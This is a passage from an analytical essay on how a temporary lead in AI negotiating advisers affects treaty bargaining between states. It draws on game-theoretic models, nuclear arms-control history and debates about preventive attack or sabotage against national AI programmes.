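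The Leader can also lose more from harsh terms than it gains. In the opening example, keeping the extra 0.02 for the 76 months after the lead ends is worth 1.52 to the Leader. If it would lose five months' stakes by fighting, as in the earlier 100-month model, a war when the lead ends would leave it about 6.5 worse off than the treaty would. Locking in the gain is therefore a mistake if it raises the chance of war by more than about 23 percentage points. Terms inside the bargaining range might do so if the Laggard's government feared a backlash at home. A Leader also negotiates with many states over many years. If its partners discovered that it had used hidden advantages to get harsh terms, it might find the next agreement harder to reach, and this loss is hard to quantify.

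The Leader may also need lock-in less than it thinks, because a state that is catching up can choose to limit its own gains. Fuerst's (2010) doctoral dissertation, *On the Strategic Implications of Power Shifts*, argues that theories of preventive war treat the rising state as passive, and instead models what that state can do before the shift arrives. In these models, spending money simply to show good intentions is useless. The rising state can avert an attack by making public promises that its leaders would suffer politically for breaking, or by taking steps that reduce its future strength. Both measures shrink the commitment problem without revealing anything about the rising state's intentions.

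In the two-period example, a small limit on the Laggard's forces may be enough to prevent war. The Leader attacked when its chance of winning was about to fall from 0.8 to 0.3. If the Laggard limited its forces so that the chance fell only to 0.45, the best peace would be worth 1.55 to the Leader, compared with 1.5 from war. The Laggard would also gain, because it would get at least 0.45 instead of the 0.3 it would expect from war.

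Fuerst's main historical example is West Germany between 1949 and 1955. France feared German recovery, so West Germany put its coal and steel under a joint European authority and accepted rearmament within Western alliances. France then agreed to a limited German army. Between 1933 and 1938, Germany saw that France was unwilling to strike and used its growing power to take the Rhineland and the Sudetenland. In the third case, domestic politics kept Egypt from reassuring Israel before 1956, and Fuerst attributes Israel's attack in the Sinai largely to that failure. These three cases illustrate the model but barely test it, and West Germany was an unusual rising state, with foreign troops on its soil and a shared enemy to the east.

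Which of these patterns to expect depends on the size of the shift relative to the cost of war. In Fuerst's model, a small shift gives the declining state no reason to attack. The rising state then has no need to reassure it, and may turn to "saber-rattling" to extract more concessions. A nuclear Laggard that trailed only in negotiating advice would therefore have little reason to calm the Leader's fears while catching up. It would be more likely to demand better terms afterwards, starting with any promises it regretted.

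## Can laggards wait or refuse?

A Laggard that trails only in negotiating advice could refuse to sign anything until its advisers are as good as the Leader's. It would avoid terms it might later regret, but would have no treaty while it waited. No published study measures this trade-off for AI, so the arithmetic here is only an illustration.

Suppose a treaty would give the two sides a combined gain of 0.2 units a month over no treaty, for 100 months. With equally good advisers, each side would get 0.1 a month. The Leader's better advisers shift the split by 0.02 in its favor, and its lead lasts 24 months. The Laggard has three options.

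- It can sign a lasting treaty now and get 100 × 0.08 = 8.
- It can wait out the lead and then sign on even terms, which gives it 76 × 0.1 = 7.6.
- It can sign a two-year treaty now and negotiate a new one afterwards, which gives it 24 × 0.08 + 76 × 0.1 = 9.52.

Waiting is the worst choice here. It beats a lasting treaty only if the gap closes within 20 months. In the tests with OpenAI's models, the side with the weaker adviser lost between 3 and 14 percent of the gains. Losses of that size would justify waiting 6 to 28 months at most.

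The Leader would get 12 from the lasting treaty, 10.48 from the two-year treaty and its successor, and 7.6 if the Laggard waited, so it would accept a short treaty if the only alternative was a wait. But if it knows that the gap will last two years, it can insist on lasting terms, because the Laggard would rather sign for 8 than wait for 7.6. If the gap will close in one year, waiting is worth 8.8 to the Laggard, so its threat to wait is credible. The Laggard therefore has a reason to understate how long the gap will last, and the Leader has a reason to overstate it.

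### When the two sides disagree about the future

The two sides may sincerely disagree about how long the lead will last. Suppose they divide one unit in each of two periods. Without a deal, the Laggard gets 0.3 this period and the Leader gets 0.6. The Laggard expects to catch up and get 0.5 next period, while the Leader expects to keep its lead and get 0.7. A treaty covering both periods would have to give the Laggard at least 0.8 and the Leader at least 1.3. That is 2.1 in total, more than the 2 units available, so the treaty fails. A treaty for this period alone has to give them only 0.3 and 0.6, so they can sign it and share the remaining 0.1.

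The long treaty fails because the two sides together expect 1.2 units next period, when there will be only 1. The Laggard's progress alone does not cause the failure. If the Leader also expected the Laggard to get 0.5 next period, it would accept 1.1 over the two periods, and the two claims would add up to 1.9.

Simsek and Yildiz (2016), in *Durability, Deadline, and Election Effects in Bargaining*, work out when this kind of optimism delays a deal. In their model, Ann and Bob bargain over a dollar. Ann's bargaining power is her chance of making the next take-it-or-leave-it offer, and it determines her share of what they save by settling now. Both know who is stronger today, and bargaining power stays fixed until an important event, such as an election, resets it. They agree on how often such events happen and disagree only about whom the next one will favour. Their optimism is the amount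 by which their expectations of their own bargaining power after that event add up to more than 1, which is 0.2 in the treaty example.

If events that shift bargaining power are rare, power is durable, and Ann and Bob cannot be very optimistic about gaining it in the near future. Whoever is stronger on the day of signing then gets a settlement that reflects that strength. Delay happens when power is about to become more durable. Suppose Ann and Bob each expect to hold three-quarters of the power on the day it becomes fixed, and a dollar on that day is worth more than two-thirds of a dollar now. Each then expects more than 50 cents from waiting, so no split of a dollar today will satisfy both.

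In general, delay occurs when *yk* > *ρ*<sub>0</sub>, where *y* is long-run optimism and *k* = *ρ*<sub>1</sub>/(*ρ*<sub>1</sub> + 1 + *y*) is the weight that current power will have in a later settlement. *ρ*<sub>0</sub> is the yearly cost of delay times the average number of years between events before the change, and *ρ*<sub>1</sub> is the same quantity after the change.

For AI advice, suppose each year of delay reduces a deal's value to both sides by 5 percent. Until the gap closes, the balance is reset every two years on average by events such as a new model or a change in export rules, so *ρ*<sub>0</sub> is 0.1. After the gap closes, such events come only every 40 years, so *ρ*<sub>1</sub> is 2 and *k* is 0.625. With optimism of 0.2, *yk* is 0.125, and the two sides stall for about the last ten months before the gap closes. If events came every 20 years after the gap closes, *yk* would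 be only about 0.09, and the two sides would sign at once.

Optimists do not always delay in this model. If events arrive at a constant rate, Ann and Bob settle immediately, because any reason to wait today would apply equally tomorrow and they would never sign. They also settle immediately if power changes all the time, since strength on the day of signing is then worth almost nothing. Bargaining tools would fit this second case fairly well if new models kept reshuffling the rankings every few months, and laggards would then gain little by holding out.

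Delays are longest when both sides foresee a single decisive event, such as the date when export controls end. With optimism of 0.2 and stable conditions before and after the event, the parties could waste up to a sixth of everything at stake. At a discount rate of 5 percent a year, a loss of that size means stalling for more than three and a half years. If each side expected to end up with all the power, they could waste half.

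The evidence for the model is thin. Simsek and Yildiz found that American Congresses in the last two years of a two-term presidency passed 37 percent fewer important laws than those in the first two years. They compared only 30 Congresses, and the difference was not statistically significant. The model's assumption that both sides know who is stronger today may also fail for AI advice. Most people with the weaker agent in Anthropic's market did not seem to notice, and a Laggard that doesn't know it is behind has no reason to wait.

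A Laggard may also refuse because the treaty itself would slow its progress. *A theory of political gridlock* (Ortner, 2017) models parties whose actions affect their popularity, and so their strength after the next election. Limits on computing could similarly affect later bargaining strength. Suppose signing for one period would prevent the Laggard from catching up, so that it would get 0.3 next period instead of 0.5. It would then want an extra 0.2 now, and the short treaty would need 0.5 for the Laggard and 0.6 for the Leader, a total of 1.1 units, which is more than is available. A Leader that knew it was about to lose its lead would gain 0.2 next period from the slowdown, so it could accept 0.4 now and the treaty would go through. A Leader that expected to stay ahead anyway would have no reason to accept less than 0.6.

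### Short terms and sunset clauses

If the obligations do not slow the Laggard down, the optimism that blocks a long treaty makes a short one easier to agree on, because each side expects to do better in the next negotiation. The Laggard could ask for a scheduled renegotiation or a sunset clause, which ends the terms on a set date unless the parties renew them. Simsek and Yildiz do not consider such treaties, since Ann and Bob, the two players in their model, divide their dollar only once.

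If the two sides disagree about whether the Laggard will catch up, they could also make its share depend on the outcome. The share might be 0.5 next period if the Laggard has caught up and 0.3 if it hasn't, and each side would sign expecting its own forecast to be right. They would need a test of whether the gap had closed, and the Laggard would have a reason to train its system to pass it.

A fixed expiry date may also lead the parties to stall as it approaches. Simsek and Yildiz find that uncertain deadlines cause shorter delays than firm ones and lead to more compromise. In their model, both players get nothing if they miss the deadline, which is harsher than the end of a treaty. Still, a clause that let either side call for talks at a few months' notice might work better than a fixed date.

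The first agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union on long-range nuclear missiles had a short term. In January 1971 Henry Kissinger, President Nixon's national security adviser, offered to accept limits on missile defences if Moscow would keep working on limits to offensive weapons, according to University of Virginia Press' *Nixon and Arms Control*. In May 1972 the two countries signed a treaty of unlimited duration on missile defences and a five-year Interim Agreement on offensive missiles. Atomic Archive's *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty I* explains that the Interim Agreement prohibited new silos for land-based missiles but allowed each side to modernise its launchers within limits. The five-year term suited both governments because they could not agree on a lasting balance. The agreement expired in 1977 before they had a replacement, but both said they would keep observing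 it.

New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic weapons, expired in February 2026 without a successor. The two countries still carry out some older measures to reduce nuclear risk, according to the European Council on Foreign Relations' *From declaration to feasibility*, but nothing binding limits their strategic forces. A Laggard that expects a sunset clause to bring a better treaty might likewise end up with no treaty.

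The Leader can accept a short treaty term and still secure lasting gains. It can ask for concessions the Laggard cannot reverse, such as handing over data or destroying old weapons. It can also propose that the treaty renew automatically unless both sides agree to end it, so the Laggard would need the Leader's consent to leave.

Short treaties are more dangerous when the Leader is losing strength as well as skill. A Leader that cannot trust the Laggard's later promises may already have a reason to attack, and a treaty covering only the first period would reassure it even less.

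### Other ways to resist a better adviser

A Laggard that wants a treaty now can try to reduce the Leader's advantage in the negotiation. No published study seems to have tested the main ways of doing this between governments, so the discussion below is mostly inferred from the experiments on AI agents and persuasion.

A laggard could ask for limits on AI during the talks, such as no devices in the room and a cap on the length and speed of written replies. The cap might remove much of AI's advantage in persuasion, which seemed to come from volume in experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues. But the Leader could agree to these limits and still have its AI rewrite its proposals overnight, where no one could check. A strict ban might even hurt a small delegation more than a large one, because it has fewer people to read the papers without AI.

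A slower procedure is easier to enforce. If the rules require several weeks between a draft and a vote, a Laggard's lawyers can read every clause and test it with several models. Each month of delay hurts the Leader more because its lead is running out, and the agents that Liang and Xu tested did worse when they were impatient. The Leader could respond with an offer that expires, or sign with other states first and present the Laggard with a finished text.

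A Laggard could benefit from a borrowed adviser because it doesn't need the best model to avoid the worst mistakes. It could run a publicly available model on its own machines, or ask an ally or an international organisation for advice. The Leader might restrict access to its models, put pressure on the ally or organisation, or offer its own system to everyone as a neutral adviser. A Laggard that distrusted the Leader's system could use it only to check draft clauses the Leader had already seen, without revealing its red lines.

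Several Laggards could also form a joint negotiating team and share their staff and models. They would first have to agree among themselves, and the Leader could offer one of them a better deal to leave. A short deadline can also weaken the team. *Studying the impact of negotiation environments on negotiation teams' performance* simulated teams that had 5 to 10 rounds to reach a deal against opponents that had 30 to 60. The short deadline did little extra harm when the opponent conceded readily. In other tests, the team members' average payoff fell by 53 percent, about twice the loss when both sides had short deadlines. The results also suggest that a team under time pressure may do better if one representative negotiates for everyone. These were software agents following fixed strategies, so the numbers mean little for diplomats.

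Finally, a Laggard can refuse to negotiate a whole subject. If it doesn't understand how a definition of large computing centres would affect it, it can leave computing out and sign the rest. This is the safest defence against clauses that affect later strength, but it removes chances to trade one issue for another. The Leader can tie the missing subject to something the Laggard wants, such as chips, or keep building computing centres without limits.

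### The Soviet Union and the freeze of 1964

Arms control gives the best-known examples of a weaker state refusing limits. The Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan, the 1946 American proposal for international control of atomic energy, when only the United States had the bomb. In January 1964, at the disarmament talks in Geneva, the United States suggested that the two sides "explore a verified freeze" of their offensive and defensive strategic nuclear weapons, according to Russian Life (2007). That month, according to American Foreign Relations' *Nuclear Strategy and Diplomacy*, Defense Secretary Robert McNamara said the United States was building a force so superior that it could ensure the destruction of both the Soviet Union and communist China. Moscow refused the freeze, which would have preserved that superiority.

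The Americans did not expect the Soviets to catch up. McNamara said in 1965 that there was "no indication" that they wanted a nuclear force as large as America's, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Decade of Détente*. *First Steps toward SALT, 1966–1969* argues that he and President Johnson were too optimistic that Moscow would concede superiority, because they thought an arms race would strain the Soviet economy too much. Soviet leaders evidently judged otherwise and built quickly. The Nixon Foundation's *A Glimpse of Nixon's Strategic Arms Concerns* (2016) gives an American estimate of 900 Soviet land-based intercontinental missile launchers in 1968, compared with 1,054 such American missiles in 1969.

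In July 1968 Johnson announced that talks would start soon. In *Moscow Sees Nuclear Parity*, a broadcast that day, Downs (1968) attributed the Soviets' willingness to negotiate to their new military position. The Soviet invasion of Czechoslovakia in August delayed the talks until November 1969. The United States still had more submarine missiles and bombers, and the OSD Historical Office, which writes the Pentagon's official history, says the Soviet build-up had achieved parity by May 1972. The Soviets therefore began negotiating while they were still catching up. By then Washington had stopped trying to stay far ahead. This fits the bargaining model, in which the two sides can settle before they are equal if they agree about where the balance is heading.

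*The Evolution of Soviet Strategic Arms, 1945-1972* (Gorton, 1980), a master's thesis based mainly on secondary sources, complicates this account. It dates an apparent Soviet decision to seek parity to 1966, two years after the refusal. Soviet leaders in 1964 may have wanted only to avoid a permanent disadvantage, without yet having a plan to catch up.

The strongest rival explanation is that Moscow objected to inspection. The United States had proposed a verified freeze, and Moscow was resisting inspectors in other negotiations too. After the partial test ban of 1963, it withdrew an earlier offer of two or three inspections a year and argued that each country could verify a full ban with its own seismic instruments, according to an official history released by the LBJ Presidential Library (2025). The 1972 agreements relied on each side's own satellites and sensors, so they needed no inspectors.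 Better verification from a distance could explain the change just as well as parity does. The evidence doesn't separate the two explanations, because Soviet forces and satellites improved over the same years.

Politics explains some of the delay but not the refusal. Khrushchev fell from power in October 1964, nine months after the American offer. His successors reacted angrily to the escalation in Vietnam, and relations nearly froze for much of the next two years, according to the State Department's Office of the Historian. Even so, the two governments signed a treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons in 1968. That treaty did not limit their own arsenals, so Moscow could sign it and keep building.

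### China's refusal of nuclear limits

China has refused American invitations to negotiate limits on its nuclear weapons for years, usually because its arsenal is much smaller. In 2020 its foreign ministry said the United States should first extend New START and reduce its own weapons to create the conditions for others to join, as Sputnik's *China Rejects Trump's Renewed Offer to Join Trilateral Arms Control Talks* reported. China repeated its refusal after New START expired, and in October 2026 a spokeswoman again said that Chinese forces were on a completely different scale from American and Russian ones. The Chinese-language report *特朗普称美正就无核化问题与中俄磋商，中方回应* (孟, 2026) quotes her as saying that it was unfair, unreasonable and impossible to ask China to join "at this stage". The words "at this stage" leave room for China to change its position later.

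The estimates support the claim about scale. In January 2026 China had about 620 warheads, the United States 5,042 and Russia 5,420, according to UA.News' *China calls participation in disarmament talks unfair*. The Pentagon expects China to have more than 1,000 by 2030. President Trump said in November that China would catch up within ten years (Tang, 2026, *China's nuclear buildup is 'hot and heavy,' Trump says*). But at 100 new warheads a year, China would need more than forty years to match the American total. If Beijing is waiting, it is probably waiting for a force it considers large enough or for American cuts, not for equal numbers.

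The kind of limit also matters. A freeze at current levels would leave China with about an eighth of America's warheads, so China might find an equal ceiling much easier to accept. New START limited each side to 700 deployed missiles and bombers. The arms-control scholar Jeffrey Lewis, cited by the European Council on Foreign Relations, thinks China would be unlikely to exceed that number even if it loaded all its launchers.

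China's latest position is slightly softer. On 19 November 2026, Xi Jinping, Trump and Vladimir Putin met in Shenzhen and agreed to hold a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing the spread of nuclear weapons, but their statement set out no steps towards limits. Xi did not repeat the demand that the United States and Russia make deep cuts first in his own remarks, according to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026). But Kang reports in *Trump, Xi, Putin Wrap Up Historic Summit With Nuclear Arms Control* that China still insists on those cuts coming first. In October its disarmament ambassador had told the United Nations that the state with the largest arsenal should make "drastic and substantive reductions", according to Xinhua's *China calls for joint efforts to address risks, challenges in nuclear field* (2026).

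China may have reasons for refusing that are largely unrelated to catching up. After nuclear talks with the United States in November 2023, it declined to continue, citing American arms sales to Taiwan. A state with a small arsenal also depends on hiding some of its weapons, and inspections to count its weapons could help an enemy find the hidden ones. China's 2025 white paper on arms control gave only a limited explanation of the country's build-up, according to the Arms Control Association's *China Signals Continuity in Nuclear Policy Paper* (2025).

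China has been more willing to cooperate on measures that don't limit the size of its forces or reveal their location. It has an agreement with Russia to give notice of missile launches, and it warned the United States and other countries before it test-fired ballistic missiles into the Pacific in 2024 and 2026. Xi also proposed a crisis channel in Shenzhen. If China is waiting for a stronger position, it should become more willing to discuss numbers as its arsenal passes 1,000 warheads. If secrecy is the main obstacle, a less intrusive way of counting weapons should matter more than the arsenal's growth. The Shenzhen dialogue began when China had only a little over 600 warheads, but it doesn't commit China to numbers or inspections, so it fits either explanation.

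## Would laggards attack or sabotage the leader's programme?

Besides waiting or refusing to sign, a Laggard could try to damage the programme that gives the Leader its edge. Nobody seems to have studied this for AI advice, but since 2025 several analysts have studied it for AGI, where the stakes would be far higher. They disagree about what governments will come to believe about AGI and how much a government could gain by attacking.

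### Four conditions for a preventive attack

The most useful framework comes from Burdette and Demelash (2025), in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a study for RAND, an American policy research organisation. Clark (2025), in *Import AI 430*, quotes the final version, in which the pressure to attack depends on four variables:

- **The expected shift in power.** A large, fast and lasting shift is the most alarming.
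- **The effectiveness of preventive strategies.** Force has to delay or stop the rival.
- **The costs of those strategies.** These include retaliation.
- **The perceived inevitability of conflict.** A government may expect either a war or intolerable demands once its rival is stronger.

After analysing three scenarios, Burdette and Demelash judge the probability of war to be low in absolute terms. It is highest if leaders believe that AGI will bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they also expect these changes to come quickly and the first state to keep its advantage. To attack, a government would also have to believe that force would work and would not escalate into a general war as bad as the outcome it feared. Few governments are likely to believe all of this.

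Evidence from other analysts mostly supports the same conclusion, though not on every variable. On the first variable, Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, expects very advanced AI to arrive through many small steps, unevenly across fields, so that no single moment would let one state impose its will. On the fourth, he says most reports find that Chinese experts expect a gradual competition and do not see a strategic defeat approaching. The second variable is the most disputed, because today's largest AI systems depend on a few huge computing centres that are hard to hide. Clark adds that slow adoption should reduce the danger, since a state that is behind may feel it has time to catch up.

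Burdette and Demelash also find that a state is more likely to attack to preserve a monopoly on AGI than to prevent one, which would make the Leader the more dangerous state. One reason may be that the Leader's motive for war grows as its advantage runs out, as in the earlier model of a temporary lead. By then the Leader would also know what its AI could do, whereas a Laggard attacking before AGI existed would be risking war based on a forecast.

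### Threatening sabotage to prevent a race

Others think that states will attack each other's AI projects unless they find a way to manage the temptation. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) propose mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), in which states sabotage any rival's bid for sole control of superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Because each state expects this response, none makes the bid. The sabotage could range from covert interference to open physical attack.

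Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* breaks the argument into three steps, with the United States as the Leader and China as the Laggard. It gives each step a probability conditional on the earlier ones.

- China expects an American superintelligence to leave it almost powerless (about 70 percent).
- China then attacks or sabotages American AI, delaying it by at least six months (about 60 percent).
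- The United States backs down instead of risking a world war (about 60 percent).

Multiplying these gives Delaney's overall estimate, a roughly 25 percent chance that MAIM slows AI by at least six months. The first two steps alone imply about a 42 percent chance that Chinese attacks cause such a delay, whether or not Washington then backs down. This is much more alarming than "low in absolute terms", but Burdette and Demelash were estimating the chance of war, while Delaney also counts cyberattacks and covert sabotage, which could be common even if war is rare. Delaney's numbers are personal judgements, and he thinks China might not act because it fears escalation or expects to catch up anyway.

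Another difficulty with Delaney's second step is that China would need to know when to act. If the United States increased its computing capacity a little at a time, no single increase might seem worth a crisis. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, answer that a threat can deter without a precise threshold, and note that the United States has never said exactly which cyberattacks would bring a nuclear response. They also propose one fairly clear warning sign, which is a large fleet of AI systems designing their own successors without human researchers.

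The main reply to MAIM is Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr's *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (2025), whose objections Mazarr restates in a later essay. They argue that neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons, and that neither is likely to have good enough intelligence to justify starting a war. Two states watching each other for the moment to strike could also easily misread what they saw. Mazarr adds that MAIM reverses the lesson of nuclear deterrence, because Cold War stability came from each side's inability to get away with a first strike, whereas MAIM depends on each side being ready to strike first.

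Hendrycks and Khoja say that most of these dangers come from the race itself and would exist without MAIM. In their view, agreed warnings and inspections would make sabotage more orderly than it would be in a panic. They think MAIM could help even if it did not stop a determined rival, because the rival would have to spend money protecting its project. But they suggest that a state with a weak AI industry, such as Russia, might prefer preventive war if it lost hope of either disrupting its rivals or stealing their best models.

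The two sides are partly answering different questions. Mazarr's point about hundreds of targets is strong against a threat to stop a whole national AI industry, but weaker against a threat to delay one training project, since a covert operation might be enough for that. Hendrycks and Khoja say that most projections allow months or years between the start of automated AI research and superintelligence. If the interval were days or weeks, as one of their critics fears, a rival would have no time to respond.

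*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root 2026) gives some theoretical support to the pessimists. In its simplest game, the United States and China would grow fastest if they cooperated, but each does better by sabotaging the other, whatever the other does. Adding powerful new weapons or the option of a first strike makes matters worse, but shared risks, such as misuse or loss of control, could make cooperation possible.

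A small example, with payoffs that are not Root's, shows how this result depends on what a saboteur expects to lose. If neither state sabotages, each gets 4. If only one does, it gets 5 and its victim gets 1. If both do, each gets 2. Each state therefore does better to sabotage, whatever the other does. Now suppose a saboteur expects to lose 1.5 on average from exposure and retaliation. It gets only 3.5 for sabotaging a peaceful rival and 0.5 when both sabotage, so both states do better to hold back. Root's model and the sceptics' view therefore differ mostly over how much a state would lose by attempting sabotage.

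### Why a visible build-up may not lead to war

In *Known Unknowns* (2014), Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro raised a different problem for theories of preventive war. If a rival can see when a state decides to build something that would shift power, the threat of attack should deter the state from building it.

Suppose a new weapon would shift 0.3 of the stakes from a watching state to the state that builds it. An attack would prevent this, but each side would lose 0.1 by it. If the watcher can see the work begin, it would attack, because losing 0.1 is better than losing 0.3. The builder knows this and does not start. If the weapon would shift only 0.05, the watcher will not attack and the builder can go ahead, so there is no war in either case.

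War becomes possible when the watcher cannot see whether its rival is building. The builder may then hope to finish in secret, and the watcher has to act on suspicion. The watcher will attack if it thinks the chance that its rival is building exceeds one in three, since a third of 0.3 is 0.1, so it may attack a rival that is building nothing. Debs and Monteiro illustrate this with the 2003 American invasion of Iraq, which turned out to have no active nuclear weapons programme.

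Bargaining tools are much harder to detect than computing centres, which satellites can see, or purchases of advanced chips, which leave records. They are software, they share most of their parts with commercial assistants, and a ministry could improve its own version on ordinary machines without anyone outside noticing. By the logic of Debs and Monteiro, a Laggard could not deter the Leader from building such tools, because it would not know when to carry out its threat.

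But secrecy causes war only when the hidden thing is worth fighting over. In the earlier estimates, based on tests between AI agents, a Laggard loses at most about 0.03 of the stakes by having a worse adviser, where war would do each side damage worth 0.1. Even a Laggard that was certain about the Leader's tools would lose over three times as much by attacking as it could save. For a nuclear Laggard, the loss from a worse adviser might reach 0.12, but the example assumed that war would do it damage worth 0.4, so the ratio is the same.

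The danger returns if the Laggard cannot tell a negotiating adviser from a war-planning system. If it thought a hidden war-planning system could shift the full 0.3, it would only need to see a one-in-three chance that the adviser was such a system for the danger to return.

### What a Laggard could gain by attacking the tools

Burdette and Demelash did not apply their framework to advice and verification tools, but extending it to a lead in those tools alone gives an even lower risk.

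Negotiating advice shifts power little or not at all, for the reasons given earlier. Force would also achieve little, because a finished model is a file that the Leader can copy to many places. Destroying a large computing centre would delay the next model but leave the current one in use. If the lead would have lasted two years without an attack, the attack might spare the Laggard only a few months of poor terms.

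In the 100-month model, a Laggard with a worse adviser loses 0.02 units a month. Sabotage that disabled the Leader's adviser for six months would prevent a loss of 0.12 units. If the Laggard would lose 5 units in a war, this sabotage would not be worth a 3 percent risk of war. Disabling the adviser for the full 24 months would prevent a loss of 0.48 units, which would justify a risk of just under 10 percent. But the earlier Laggard, which expected a lead to reduce its chance of winning by 20 percentage points, preferred war to the best peace on offer, so the risk of war would not deter it from sabotage.

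Laggards would do better to undermine the Leader's trust in its advisory tools than to destroy them. Delaney notes that a state could secretly tamper with a rival's AI, or claim to have done so, and the rival might then stop trusting it for sensitive work. A foreign minister who suspected that her AI adviser had been altered to serve the other side would probably stop using it, even if she was wrong. Claiming to have tampered would take little effort and destroy nothing, but the claim would also be easy to make falsely, so the Leader might learn to ignore it.

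The case for attacking verification tools is more mixed, because a tool that inspects weapons could also help target them. If the tool needs access to a Laggard's sites, the Laggard can refuse entry instead of attacking. But it could not opt out of a system that finds missiles from a distance, perhaps by combining satellite images with other data, and it might try to blind the sensors in a crisis. Hiding and moving its missiles would be safer, and states already do both.

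The final variable is the expectation of conflict. A tool lead on its own gives a Laggard reason to expect worse deals, but not an invasion. But if the Leader used its first good year to push through harsh terms on computing or trade, the Laggard might come to expect intolerable demands each year and worry more about the next AI system than it had about the first.

### The Soviet and Chinese bomb programmes

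The United States faced a version of this choice from 1945 to 1949, when it alone had atomic weapons and its officials knew that the Soviet Union was trying to build them. In 1946 General Leslie Groves, who had run the wartime bomb project, wrote that if the United States were truly realistic, it would destroy any unfriendly country's capacity to make such weapons. The government never adopted this as policy.

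On the four variables, the expected shift was enormous, but force did not look effective. The United States had only about a dozen atomic bombs in 1947, and a Soviet army that survived an attack could still have occupied much of Western Europe. American planners also did not know how soon the shift would come. In 1948 the CIA thought the most likely date for a Soviet bomb was mid-1953, but the first test came in August 1949. In April 1950 NSC-68, a major review of American strategy, considered preventive war and rejected it. It argued that an atomic attack probably would not force Moscow to surrender, and that most Americans would find an unprovoked attack unacceptable. President Truman publicly rejected preventive war that September.

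The Soviet Union, the laggard in the race to build an atomic bomb, stole from the American programme rather than attacking it. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who worked on the American bomb, passed design details to Soviet intelligence, and the first Soviet device closely followed the American plutonium bomb.

President Kennedy was alarmed at the prospect of a Chinese bomb, and in July 1963 he had his envoy in Moscow explore whether the Soviet Union might join in action against China's programme. Khrushchev was not interested. William Burr and Jeffrey Richelson, who reconstructed the American debate from declassified files in 2000, describe a 1964 study in which Robert Johnson, a State Department planner, concluded that a Chinese bomb would not change the balance of power enough to justify serious political damage or military risks. In September 1964 President Johnson's senior advisers decided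 against an unprovoked American attack, and China tested its first bomb the next month.

That test also showed how hard it would have been to choose the right targets. American analysts had expected China's first bomb to use plutonium, but it used enriched uranium, so an attack on the facilities that seemed most important might have missed the ones that supplied the bomb. A programme to improve negotiating software would be easier to hide than a uranium plant.

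Both cases support Burdette and Demelash's judgement that war is unlikely, even in the situation they consider more dangerous, where a leading state is considering force to protect its position. But two cases cannot establish a rule, and both involved the same country. The United States and Israel have since bombed nuclear facilities in countries without nuclear weapons. Hendrycks and Khoja cite the American effort to stop Iran's programme as a model for MAIM. That effort shows that states do attack programmes when the target has limited means to hit back, but it is weaker evidence about whether a Laggard would attack a stronger state.

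### Theft, pressure and bans

A laggard has easier ways than force to respond to a tool lead, and theft seems the most attractive. In his chapter for Kreps and colleagues, Mueller suggests that China might let the United States reach AGI first, expecting to put the technology to better use itself. Under that strategy, China would prioritize espionage, and an attack would be counterproductive because it would slow the research China hoped to copy. Hendrycks and Khoja describe security at most AI laboratories as "remarkably lax".

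Theft should help the Laggard more with bargaining tools than with AI in general. Delaney doubts that China could compete even with the same models as the United States, because it has fewer advanced chips. A delegation that wants advice on a treaty needs far fewer chips. A stolen copy would give the Laggard equally good advice, and the Laggard could also use it to work out what advice the Leader's negotiators were probably getting. If the Laggard later revealed the theft, the Leader would have to replace a tool it had come to rely on.

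Spying may also make war less likely by replacing suspicion with knowledge. In the example from Debs and Monteiro, a Laggard that found only a drafting assistant would have no reason to attack. Delaney therefore lists weaker security among the policies that someone who favours MAIM might support. Weaker security would be risky for the Leader, however, because a spy who could confirm that its tools are harmless could also steal them.

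Laggards can use economic pressure to make harsh terms less attractive to the Leader without attacking its tools. In 2025 China required licences for exports of several rare earths, metals that American manufacturers need, and suspended its broadest controls after reaching a deal with Washington. A Laggard with a similar hold over the Leader could use it to make up for a worse adviser. But pressure can provoke retaliation, and it works only for Laggards that have something the Leader needs.

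A ban on foreign AI protects a Laggard's secrets more than its bargaining position. In 2025 Taiwan and Australia banned the Chinese company DeepSeek's AI from government devices on security grounds. Under such a ban, the Leader's delegation still has its better AI adviser, and the Laggard may lose access to a good foreign one.

### Preventing an attack

In Mueller's view, the AI race will lead to war only if leaders want to use force and deterrence fails. He sets out three ways to keep a rival from deciding to attack. Denial makes an attack seem unlikely to succeed, for example by dispersing or protecting AI facilities. Punishment uses the threat of retaliation to make an attack seem not worthwhile. Reassurance and reward make peace more attractive, for example through transparency or sharing technology.

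An advisory tool is easy to protect, since a few secure copies would survive almost any attack, but the training centres behind it are harder to defend. Burdette and Demelash recommend dispersed and redundant centres if AGI depends on very large ones. Hendrycks and Khoja worry that heavy protection could look like a drastic escalation, as if the Leader were preparing to race for dominance. Secrecy carries a similar risk, since a Laggard that cannot see inside a protected centre may assume the worst.

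Threats of punishment work poorly against cyberattacks and sabotage, which seem the most likely forms of attack. The Leader may not know who was responsible, and even if it did, a threat to go to war over a disabled negotiating assistant would not be credible. Reassurance addresses the Laggard's motive for attacking, and it matters most when the Laggard fears a power shift that the Leader does not intend. But reassurance is also subject to the commitment problem, because the Leader could change its mind once it was stronger.

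RAND's newer proposals put more weight on surviving an attack than on threatening one. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) advise the United States to make its AI industry more resilient and to develop defences against rivals' AI-enabled weapons. Their strategy aims to avoid disaster whatever course AI takes and to keep later choices open, rather than to win the race or slow it. Mazarr recommends a similar mix of resilience and restraint, including formal promises by the United States and China not to attack each other's AI progress.

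A Laggard could use the same approach. If its forces could withstand the Leader's AI and its negotiators could decline to sign lasting terms, two years of worse advice would do it little harm. It would have even less reason to attack, and the Leader would gain less from pressing it during its lead. A poor or non-nuclear Laggard may be unable to build this kind of resilience, and would have to rely more on allies or on the Leader's promises.

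## Can laggards trust verification tools built by the leader?

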